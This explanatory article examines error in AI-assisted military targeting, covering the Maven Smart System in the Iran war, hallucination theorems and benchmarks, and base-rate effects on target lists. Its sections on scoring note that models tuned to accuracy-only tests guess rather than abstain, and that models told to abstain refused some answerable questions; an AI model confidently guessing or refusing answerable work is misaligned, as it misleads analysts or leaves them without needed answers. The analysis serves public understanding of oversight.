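# Error and bias in AI-assisted military targeting, and what human review can correct

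## How AI systems take part in choosing what to strike

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose a weapon for it and judge afterwards whether the attack worked. Under NATO doctrine, a target can be an area, structure, object, person or group of people. The United States uses a narrower definition and has entered a formal reservation to NATO's. The United States and Israel now use AI in targeting, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that the militaries of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom do too.

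The AI systems that help choose targets are mainly decision-support systems, which gather information and recommend options while a person makes the decision. A legal study, *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, lists typical outputs as a proposed target, an estimate of collateral damage (the harm to civilians an attack would probably cause), and a suggested course of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on.

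### From a data feed to a damage report

A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, divides targeting into six phases that run from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays a description of the daily work by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. In his account, a commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders that send aircraft out.

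Suppose the directorate takes an interest in a warehouse on the edge of an enemy city, where trucks arrive at night. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls supply the data. People decide what they want to know, but software does most of the sorting because there is far too much data for analysts to look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. So an image-recognition program scans the images, draws a box round each truck and attaches a label. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label.

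At this point the military knows that there are trucks, but it is harder to establish whose they are and what the warehouse is for. Software can check the address against classified databases, intercepted messages and public social media posts, and a language model can summarize the results in a paragraph. Analysts have to decide whether the evidence shows that the warehouse is a military site, and whether it or the building next door belongs on the no-strike list.

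The next step is choosing a weapon. Software ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and other tools estimate collateral damage. The weaponeer picks from the list and the lawyer gives advice. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Those who plan or approve an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take feasible precautions against civilian harm. The ICRC stresses that these duties bind the people who use a system, not the system itself.

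A commander then approves or refuses the strike. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. Human review means a person's check of a machine recommendation before anyone acts on it. Most people associate the term with the commander's decision, but the analyst who accepted the label "truck" three stages earlier was also doing human review. A commander who sees only the finished file depends on that analyst having checked properly.

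After a strike, drones and satellites photograph the site again. Software helps to compare the new images with the old ones and collate reports, and analysts judge what the strike destroyed. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US system can review damage reports and produce new target lists from them within minutes. A mistaken damage report can therefore put the same site back on a target list, or add a neighbouring site by mistake.

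### Image recognition, scores for people, and language models

The AI programs that the United States used to choose targets in Iran take in different data from the ones Israel used in Gaza, and they go wrong in different ways. RUSI observes that commentators quickly drew parallels between the two when the US use became news, but the comparison obscures these differences.

Image recognition uses a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function. Developers train it on images that people have labelled until it can mark similar objects in new images. For each object, it gives a position, a label and a score for how strongly the picture matches the label. It can identify a truck but cannot tell from the pixels whether the driver is a soldier or a civilian. Some labels nevertheless include a guess about who a person is. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars,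 a group that monitors civilian harm, the software classifies four figures loading crates as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait.

Systems that score people from records use proxies, measurable traits that stand in for one that nobody can observe directly, because no database reliably identifies members of the enemy army. The best-known real example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to score residents of Gaza. In the Airwars story, the software gives every resident a score from 1 to 10, using call records, social media links and facial-recognition cameras. A 30-year-old man named Christo gets a seven. About 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has made six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near one of its bases three times. In a garrison town, all of this could also be true of a soldier's brother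 or a bread deliveryman.

The fictional army treats a score of seven or more as membership. Seven is its threshold, the score at which a system starts marking people or objects as possible targets. If Christo is a civilian, marking him is a false positive, a civilian person or object wrongly marked as a military target. A real fighter who scores six is a false negative, a real military target that the system fails to mark. Raising the threshold to eight would take Christo off the list, along with every fighter who scores seven. Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires better evidence or a better model. Someone chooses the threshold long before an analyst opens Christo's file. Image recognition also has thresholds, since someone must decide how strong a match has to be before a box appears on the screen.

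Large language models (LLMs) work on text and, increasingly, images. They translate intercepts, summarise reports, answer an analyst's questions, and can rank items or propose plans. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, which includes the question and any documents that the surrounding software has supplied. If an analyst has asked about the warehouse and the answer so far is "The trucks are probably carrying", the model might give "ammunition" a probability of 0.40, "food" 0.25 and "furniture" 0.05 (invented numbers), and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again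 for the next token, repeating this a few hundred times for a 200-word answer.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over very large amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Many recent models write out long working before they answer, and they produce it in the same way.

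The 0.40 is the probability of a word in a sentence, not the probability that there is ammunition in the trucks. If one of the supplied reports mentions ammunition crates, "ammunition" becomes a more likely continuation, and the answer may well be right. If no report mentions the cargo, the model can still complete the sentence just as smoothly. Developers can connect a model to a database or a search tool, which helps, but the model receives the results as more text (or images) to continue from.

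### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The US military's main targeting software combines several of these tools. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have computers go through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir, a US data-integration company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, which resembles a live map with tools attached. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Yellow boxes on the screen mark objects found by image recognition. A user can select one, compare the weapons in range and order the strike without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take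 eight or nine separate systems, with staff transferring detections from one to the next.

Language models were a late addition to this process. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Claude was the LLM in Maven when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026.

Published accounts differ on Claude's role. Klare writes that after the merger with Claude, commanders could have the combined system generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that did not itself recommend targets and mostly helped other modules work together. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, similarly says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software,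 much like a chatbot, and was not connected to anything that could fire. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of image detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts work out an adversary's intentions.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Klare describes the combined system and does not say which component did the ranking. Kahn and Defense One describe only the language model, and agree that it was some steps removed from the strike itself. The public evidence suggests that image recognition and database matching produced most of the candidates, and that the language model worked on what those tools had already found. How much the model influenced the choice of targets is unknown. But summarising is close to recommending. An analyst who reads a summary of 3,000 detections will look first at the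 dozen it mentions, even if nobody calls it a recommendation.

The pace of strikes is better documented. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Klare reports White House figures of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Use of the system grew with the war. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September.

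A count of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours doesn't show how long people spent on each target. The average of 86 seconds per strike is misleading because planners assemble much of the target database before a war and many officers work in parallel, so some files may have had weeks of attention and others almost none. RUSI says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. Staffing comparisons are more informative. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. These were exercises, not combat, but a hundredfold cut in staff also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake.

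These numbers all measure speed and volume, not the share of struck sites that were military. The White House said that all the sites were military, but The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. CSIS judged that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gave no error rate to support this.

The Pentagon says Maven no longer runs on Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop certain limits on military use, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Marine Corps had already ruled out Claude for its own use of Maven in March (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael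 was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven's users now had newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and found Grok much faster, but he did not specify the versions (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). More detail may be slow to come. A March order put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of Maven; that office has since been renamed the SIO, and experts are pressing it to tell the public as much as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

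Reviewers who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed double-checking. Kahn worries, in Scientific American, that after the change of model they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

### Four ways to strike the wrong thing

A strike can hit civilians whom nobody meant to hit for quite different reasons, and a human reviewer has a different chance against each.

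Sometimes the data are wrong because an address is out of date, a sensor is faulty, or someone mislabelled a building years ago. Every later step can then work as designed and still lead to the wrong place. The US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab seems to have started with what RUSI describes as faulty historical data. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the same database will not find the error.

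A wrong inference is a false conclusion drawn from accurate data. Christo did make six calls to soldiers, but that does not show that he is a soldier. In the same story, the software intercepts a text message in a regional dialect, and the translation contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure. The message is real, but the software may misinterpret it. A reviewer can do more about this kind of error if they see the evidence behind the conclusion and know enough to interpret it. The analyst in the story does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

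People can misjudge a target even when the file contains enough evidence to judge it correctly. Christo's analyst has three minutes, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. A commander may also underestimate the number of civilians nearby, or accept a risk to them that the law does not allow. Adding a reviewer helps only if that person has enough time and some reason to disagree.

Weapons can also fail, and no check on the choice of target can catch that. Even when the target is military, the analysis is sound, and the approval is proper, a missile can land in the next street because its guidance fails.

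Real cases often combine several of these. RUSI calls Minab a human error rather than a machine error, arguing that people had failed to keep the intelligence up to date. By that reasoning, a person would be responsible for almost any bad entry in a database. This is a fair way to assign blame, but to prevent such errors, it helps to ask at which step the false belief entered the process and whether anyone after that step had separate information that could have exposed it.

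## Why a language model keeps making some mistakes

A language model's summary is one way a false belief can enter a target file. Language models can produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argues that these are unavoidable, an "inherent property" of the models "given their probabilistic nature". She also writes that the models often reach only 50% accuracy and are unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in their training data. The evidence differs a lot from one claim to the next.

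### Random errors and repeated errors

Because the software can pick tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. In the warehouse example, the model gave "ammunition" a probability of 0.40 and "food" 0.25. Suppose the trucks really carry food. If an analyst asks 100 times, about 40 answers will name ammunition and about 25 will name food. If the software instead always takes the most likely token, all 100 answers will name ammunition, and the error rate on this question rises from 75% to 100%. If the trucks had carried ammunition, the same change would have cut the error rate from 60% to zero.

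Always choosing the most likely token removes random variation between runs, but it does not correct systematic error, where the model's probabilities favour a wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Some researchers reserve the word "confabulation" for the birthday pattern. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent when someone repeats the question.

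The difference matters to a reviewer because asking twice can expose a confabulation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in Nature. A model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. Across 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of the time, the check reduced the number of wrong answers but also removed some right ones. It can't catch an answer that is wrong in the same way both times. It catches nothing if the software always picks the most likely token, because the two answers are then identical.

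So randomness is a poor explanation for the errors that are hardest to catch. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof that every model must err. The proof treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, so the result holds without any randomness.

### Writing is harder than sorting

A better explanation starts with training. Kalai and colleagues (three researchers then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech) prove that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, would still write some false statements even if all its training text were accurate. Their proof compares writing with an easier task.

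The easier task is sorting finished statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this, since it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

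**error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ**

The error rate is the probability that what the model writes is false, and the sorting error is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes the statements above the cutoff, taken together, and how often they occur in its training text.

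The proof starts by doubling the sorting error. Because the test is half real text and half errors, this gives the share of real text that falls below the cutoff plus the share of possible errors that land above it. Each error above the cutoff has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model must write such errors at least as often as their share of the list. The model writes statements from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in the training text, to within δ. Each valid statement there has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they have a small total probability, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of what the model writes from below the cutoff is false.

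When a model is asked for the birthday of someone the training data never mention, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text always answers such questions with a date, a model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. This is correct for the errors but wrong for the valid half of the test, so the sorting error is 1/2. No answer lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

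A model that answers "I don't know" to everything writes nothing false, although its sorting error is still 1/2. Its δ rises to 1, because its entire output is a response that never appears in the training text. The lower bound then falls below zero, so the theorem allows for a model that makes no errors, but such a model has to write quite differently from the text it learned from.

Base training, by contrast, tends to reduce δ. It lowers the loss, which is small when the model gives high probabilities to real text. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every statement above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is exactly the difference that δ measures. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment to s will reduce the loss, and training will tend to find that adjustment.

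A low δ is a weak form of calibration, which means agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibrated models still make errors, but their stated confidence would help a reviewer decide what to check. Of 100 statements made at 90% confidence, about ten would be false, and statements made at 60% would need more checking. OpenAI figures reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that the company's GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after base training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the probability of that token is also the probability of the answer, but no single token's probability gives the probability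 that a paragraph about a warehouse is correct.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem applies to all text, but in practice it matters only where valid text is hard to sort from errors. Spelling follows patterns, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, notes that spelling errors disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't infer it from other examples if the date wasn't in its training data.

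Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for facts of this kind, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Facts the model has seen only once can help predict its errors on facts it has never seen. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%, because when many species have been caught only once, many others have probably not been caught at all. Likewise, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's birthdays are probably missing from it.

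The exact bound subtracts δ and two small corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million examples, this correction is about 0.12, so a 20% share of one-off facts guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate stays close to the share of one-off facts, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for this type of fact.

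Country capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The name of whoever leased a warehouse on the edge of an enemy city last spring may appear once or not at all, like the pet's birthday, so a model is probably more likely to get it wrong. This is an extrapolation, because Kalai and colleagues did not study military facts. It also applies only when the model answers from memory. If the surrounding software supplies the lease, the model only has to read it, and studies that Kalai and colleagues cite find that search reduces hallucination. But search doesn't help when the lease is not in the database, and it may not help with miscalculations such as miscounting the Ds.

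That miscount is a more hopeful kind of error, in which the information is present but the model handles it badly. Older "trigram" models chose each word using only the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Averaged over the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. Later models use more of the preceding text and don't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 received "DEEPSEEK" in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hid the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. So a better model can remove some systematic errors completely, and a failure from two years ago is weak evidence about a current system.

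### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think this has worked less well than it could have because of how the industry scores models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstention (declining to answer when not sure enough) earns zero. Of ten popular tests examined in the 2025 version, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

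Ranking models by accuracy alone can put a model that makes more errors first. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained, so it made far fewer errors but came second.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a mistake costs three points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If it costs nine, the chance has to be above 90%. The average score for answering works out as follows, against zero for "I don't know":

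| Chance of being right | No penalty | Mistake costs 3 | Mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An analyst who asks whether a building is a barracks would presumably prefer the scoring in the right-hand column, and a model that developers have tuned to score well under the left-hand column will answer too often. It is less clear how much of today's guessing comes from these incentives. The experiment in the Nature version tests which scoring rules would favour adopting the ask-twice check, and doesn't measure how much guessing the old rules caused.

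Khlaaf supports her claim that hallucination is inherent by saying that the companies themselves expect it to persist. Work from OpenAI by Kalai and colleagues only partly bears this out. They say that accuracy cannot reach 100% because some questions will always be unanswerable, but also that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They blame training goals and scoring for the rest. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells language models, but that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct.

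### A proof that every model errs on something

Xu and colleagues reach a broader conclusion with an argument that does not depend on probability or training text. They ask whether any computer program could answer every question correctly.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of language models and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then chooses the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. If the first model answers the first question with "depot", the correct answer could be "bakery". If the second model answers the second question with "convoy", the correct answer could be "school bus". Every model on the list therefore gets at least one answer wrong. In a stronger version, the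 correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model up to that point on the list. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth question and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

No amount of training data or computing power prevents this. But the "truth" in the proof is constructed to contradict the models and has nothing to do with what is in a real warehouse. Xu and colleagues connect the two by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, which seems to me the weakest step in their argument.

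and also the one on which their practical conclusions rest. The theorem guarantees that some possible set of truths would defeat a given model. It doesn't establish that ours is such a set, or how often the model would fail if it were. Nor does the proof use anything particular to language models. It applies equally to a spreadsheet or to the older targeting software that Maven replaced.

Xu and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't cover databases and human control because these supply information beyond the training examples. They still say it follows directly from the theorem that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids. That may be good advice, but the theorem would also hold for a program that failed on only one question in ten billion.

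Other researchers have replied that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers over a wide range of questions. In the tests reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three older OpenAI models hallucinated on 30–50% of items. An instruction to abstain when unsure cut this to between 0 and 6%, but two of the models then also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. In targeting, when a model refuses a question, an analyst has to answer it and may have three minutes to do so.

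*Innovation* (2026) explains that in one well-known mathematical framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. A theorem that uses this definition is partly about whether a model can produce new statements, so an analyst who wants to know whether the trucks carry food should not read too much into it.

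In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. If half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on, and a model fails on every question longer than 20 words, the chance that a user asks one of those questions is about one in a million. They prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good data and some advance knowledge of how long the questions will be. They conclude that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm.

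That is a fair answer to Xu and colleagues, but "enough good data" is hard to get in a war. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the training data differ from the real world.

### When the enemy changes lorries

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which it is used. Kalai and colleagues list it among the ordinary causes of error and give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Some models may get this wrong because the wording is unusual, although the answer is simple.

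Shift can also ruin calibration without any visible sign. Suppose a model marks 1,000 trucks as military with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are. Then the enemy moves its ammunition into bread vans and gives its old trucks to a relief agency. The next 1,000 trucks look the same to the analyst and the model still gives them 90%, but only 600 are military (these numbers are invented). Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, so a model that was well calibrated in last year's exercises may not be in a real war. A change in the base rate, the share of trucks that are military, can have the same effect.

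Khlaaf is right to worry about the fog of war, but later evidence has weakened her wider claim that these models are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. No training set contained that answer. However, a mathematical problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and software can check the proof. In targeting, the enemy can move or disguise itself as civilian, and software can't check the model's answer in the same way.

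### Five steps at 98%

Target files pass through several automated steps, and small error rates add up. Suppose software recognises trucks, translates an intercept, matches the address to a database, summarises the reports and ranks the site. If each step is right 98% of the time, and an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. About 96 of every 1,000 files would contain at least one error. For all five steps to be right 98% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

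The 90% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, but real errors often cluster. If all five steps failed on the same files, perhaps because the satellite image was blurred and the address was out of date, only 20 files in 1,000 would be wrong. If no two errors fell on the same file, 100 would be wrong. The 90% figure is therefore close to the worst case for steps of this quality.

The calculation also assumes that every error makes the file wrong and that no later step corrects it. Extra steps can help, as they did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word before counting its letters. The same calculation applies to five clerks as to five programs.

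### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks models hard factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly instead of declining, out of only those it failed to answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

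A hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions a model did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% of questions right and an overall score of 43. The overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 24% wrong and declined the other 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 24 out of 33, or 73%, even though it had the highest accuracy of any model on the list. Argon's rate of 4% means that it answered at most 4 in every 100 questions wrongly.

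The spread between 4% and 59% suggests that hallucination does not occur at a fixed rate inherent to the technology. The rate does not track ability either. Carbon scores 9 points higher than Argon on the firm's general index, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), but guesses nearly three times as often. The lowest rate in the September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declined almost every question it could not answer. Much depends on what developers have taught a model to do when it is unsure. Outsiders can't look up the scores of the models now in Maven, because the Pentagon has not specified their versions.

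Kelly and colleagues, at Google, gave 18 models 544 text and image prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photo. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and could solve every family when given four tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%.

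Most of that gap looks like random error, since the models could do the tasks but sometimes failed. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general. The results are still a concern for targeting, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

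Khlaaf gives no source for her 50% figure, but it resembles older results on hard factual questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience when it came out in November 2025, which means that the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed was 57% in April 2026 and 67% by September. The 50% figure was a reasonable description of many models' results on one difficult test, but it is wrong as a general accuracy rate, because the same model can score 67% on obscure facts and 97% on easy questions, and no one has shown that either kind of question resembles a target file.

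The theorems give good reason to expect some errors to recur, above all on facts that are rare in the training data and in conditions that have changed since training. But they don't give an error rate for an assistant that can abstain and look things up, and they don't cover human performance. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning puzzles and trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7%. The SimpleBench site used to say that this was higher than the score of every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but it has since removed that statement. Nine people's scores on puzzles are weak evidence of how a model would compare with a trained intelligence analyst. Finding out whether a model makes more mistakes than the analysts who used to do its job would require testing both on the same files.

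## Rare targets, large numbers and unequal groups

Even if someone ran that test and the software did very well, its error rate alone would not be enough to work out how many of the people it marks are combatants. That number also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of combatants in the population. In most cities at war, combatants are a small minority.

### A 1% error rate and a list that is half wrong

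Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 (1%) are combatants and 99,000 are civilians. The military scores everyone from phone records, using a system that finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians as combatants. The resulting list contains 900 combatants and 990 civilians. Its precision, the share of positive identifications that are correct, is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%.

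The system has not malfunctioned. It is wrong about only 1% of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for every combatant. Expecting the list to be 99% right because of that 1% error rate is the base-rate fallacy.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The system classifies 98.9% of the city's adults correctly, but a system that marked nobody would classify 99% correctly.

An "error rate" can therefore mean several things. In this city it could be 1% (the share of civilians marked), 10% (the share of combatants missed), 1.1% (the share of all adults misclassified) or 52% (the share of the list who are civilians). *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that even "false positive" is ambiguous enough to cause misunderstandings between the builders and users of such systems. Lavender's reported error rate is 10%, which the Lieber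 Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, takes to mean that thousands of civilians may have been wrongly marked. That rate would be far worse if it meant a tenth of all civilians than if it meant a tenth of the list.

Odds give the same result. Before anyone looks at the phone records, the odds that a random adult is a combatant are 1 to 99. The system marks 90% of combatants and 1% of civilians, so a mark is 90 times as likely for a combatant as for a civilian. Multiplying the initial odds by 90 gives odds of 90 to 99, or a 48% chance that a marked adult is a combatant.

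A factor of 90, called the likelihood ratio, is optimistic. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score criminal defendants, when the task is to predict violent reoffending. That ratio gives a precision of 47% at a base rate of 17.3% and 8% at a base rate of 2%, and would give about 4% in the invented city. Predicting a future crime is a different task from recognising a current member of an armed group, so COMPAS is only a rough guide to what phone records could achieve.

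The problem gets worse as the target gets rarer. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, Schneier considers a system that searches a trillion everyday events, such as emails and purchases, for ten terrorist plots, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. Police would face a billion false alarms for every real plot and have 27 million leads to investigate each day.

### What a higher threshold costs

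A commander who considers 990 civilians too many can raise the threshold. The table shows three threshold settings for the same system in the same city. The middle row is the original example, and the error rates in all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Combatants marked | Civilians marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 97%, wrongly marks 5%) | 970 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Middle (finds 90%, wrongly marks 1%) | 900 | 990 | 48% |
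| High (finds 60%, wrongly marks 0.1%) | 600 | 99 | 86% |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one removes 891 civilians from the list, but also 300 combatants. Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds 70 combatants and 3,960 civilians, so fewer than 2% of the added names are correct. A list's average precision can make its last entries look more accurate than they are.

Raising the threshold further may not help much. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false positives very quickly, but past a certain point the system also loses real targets quickly, and precision can level off.

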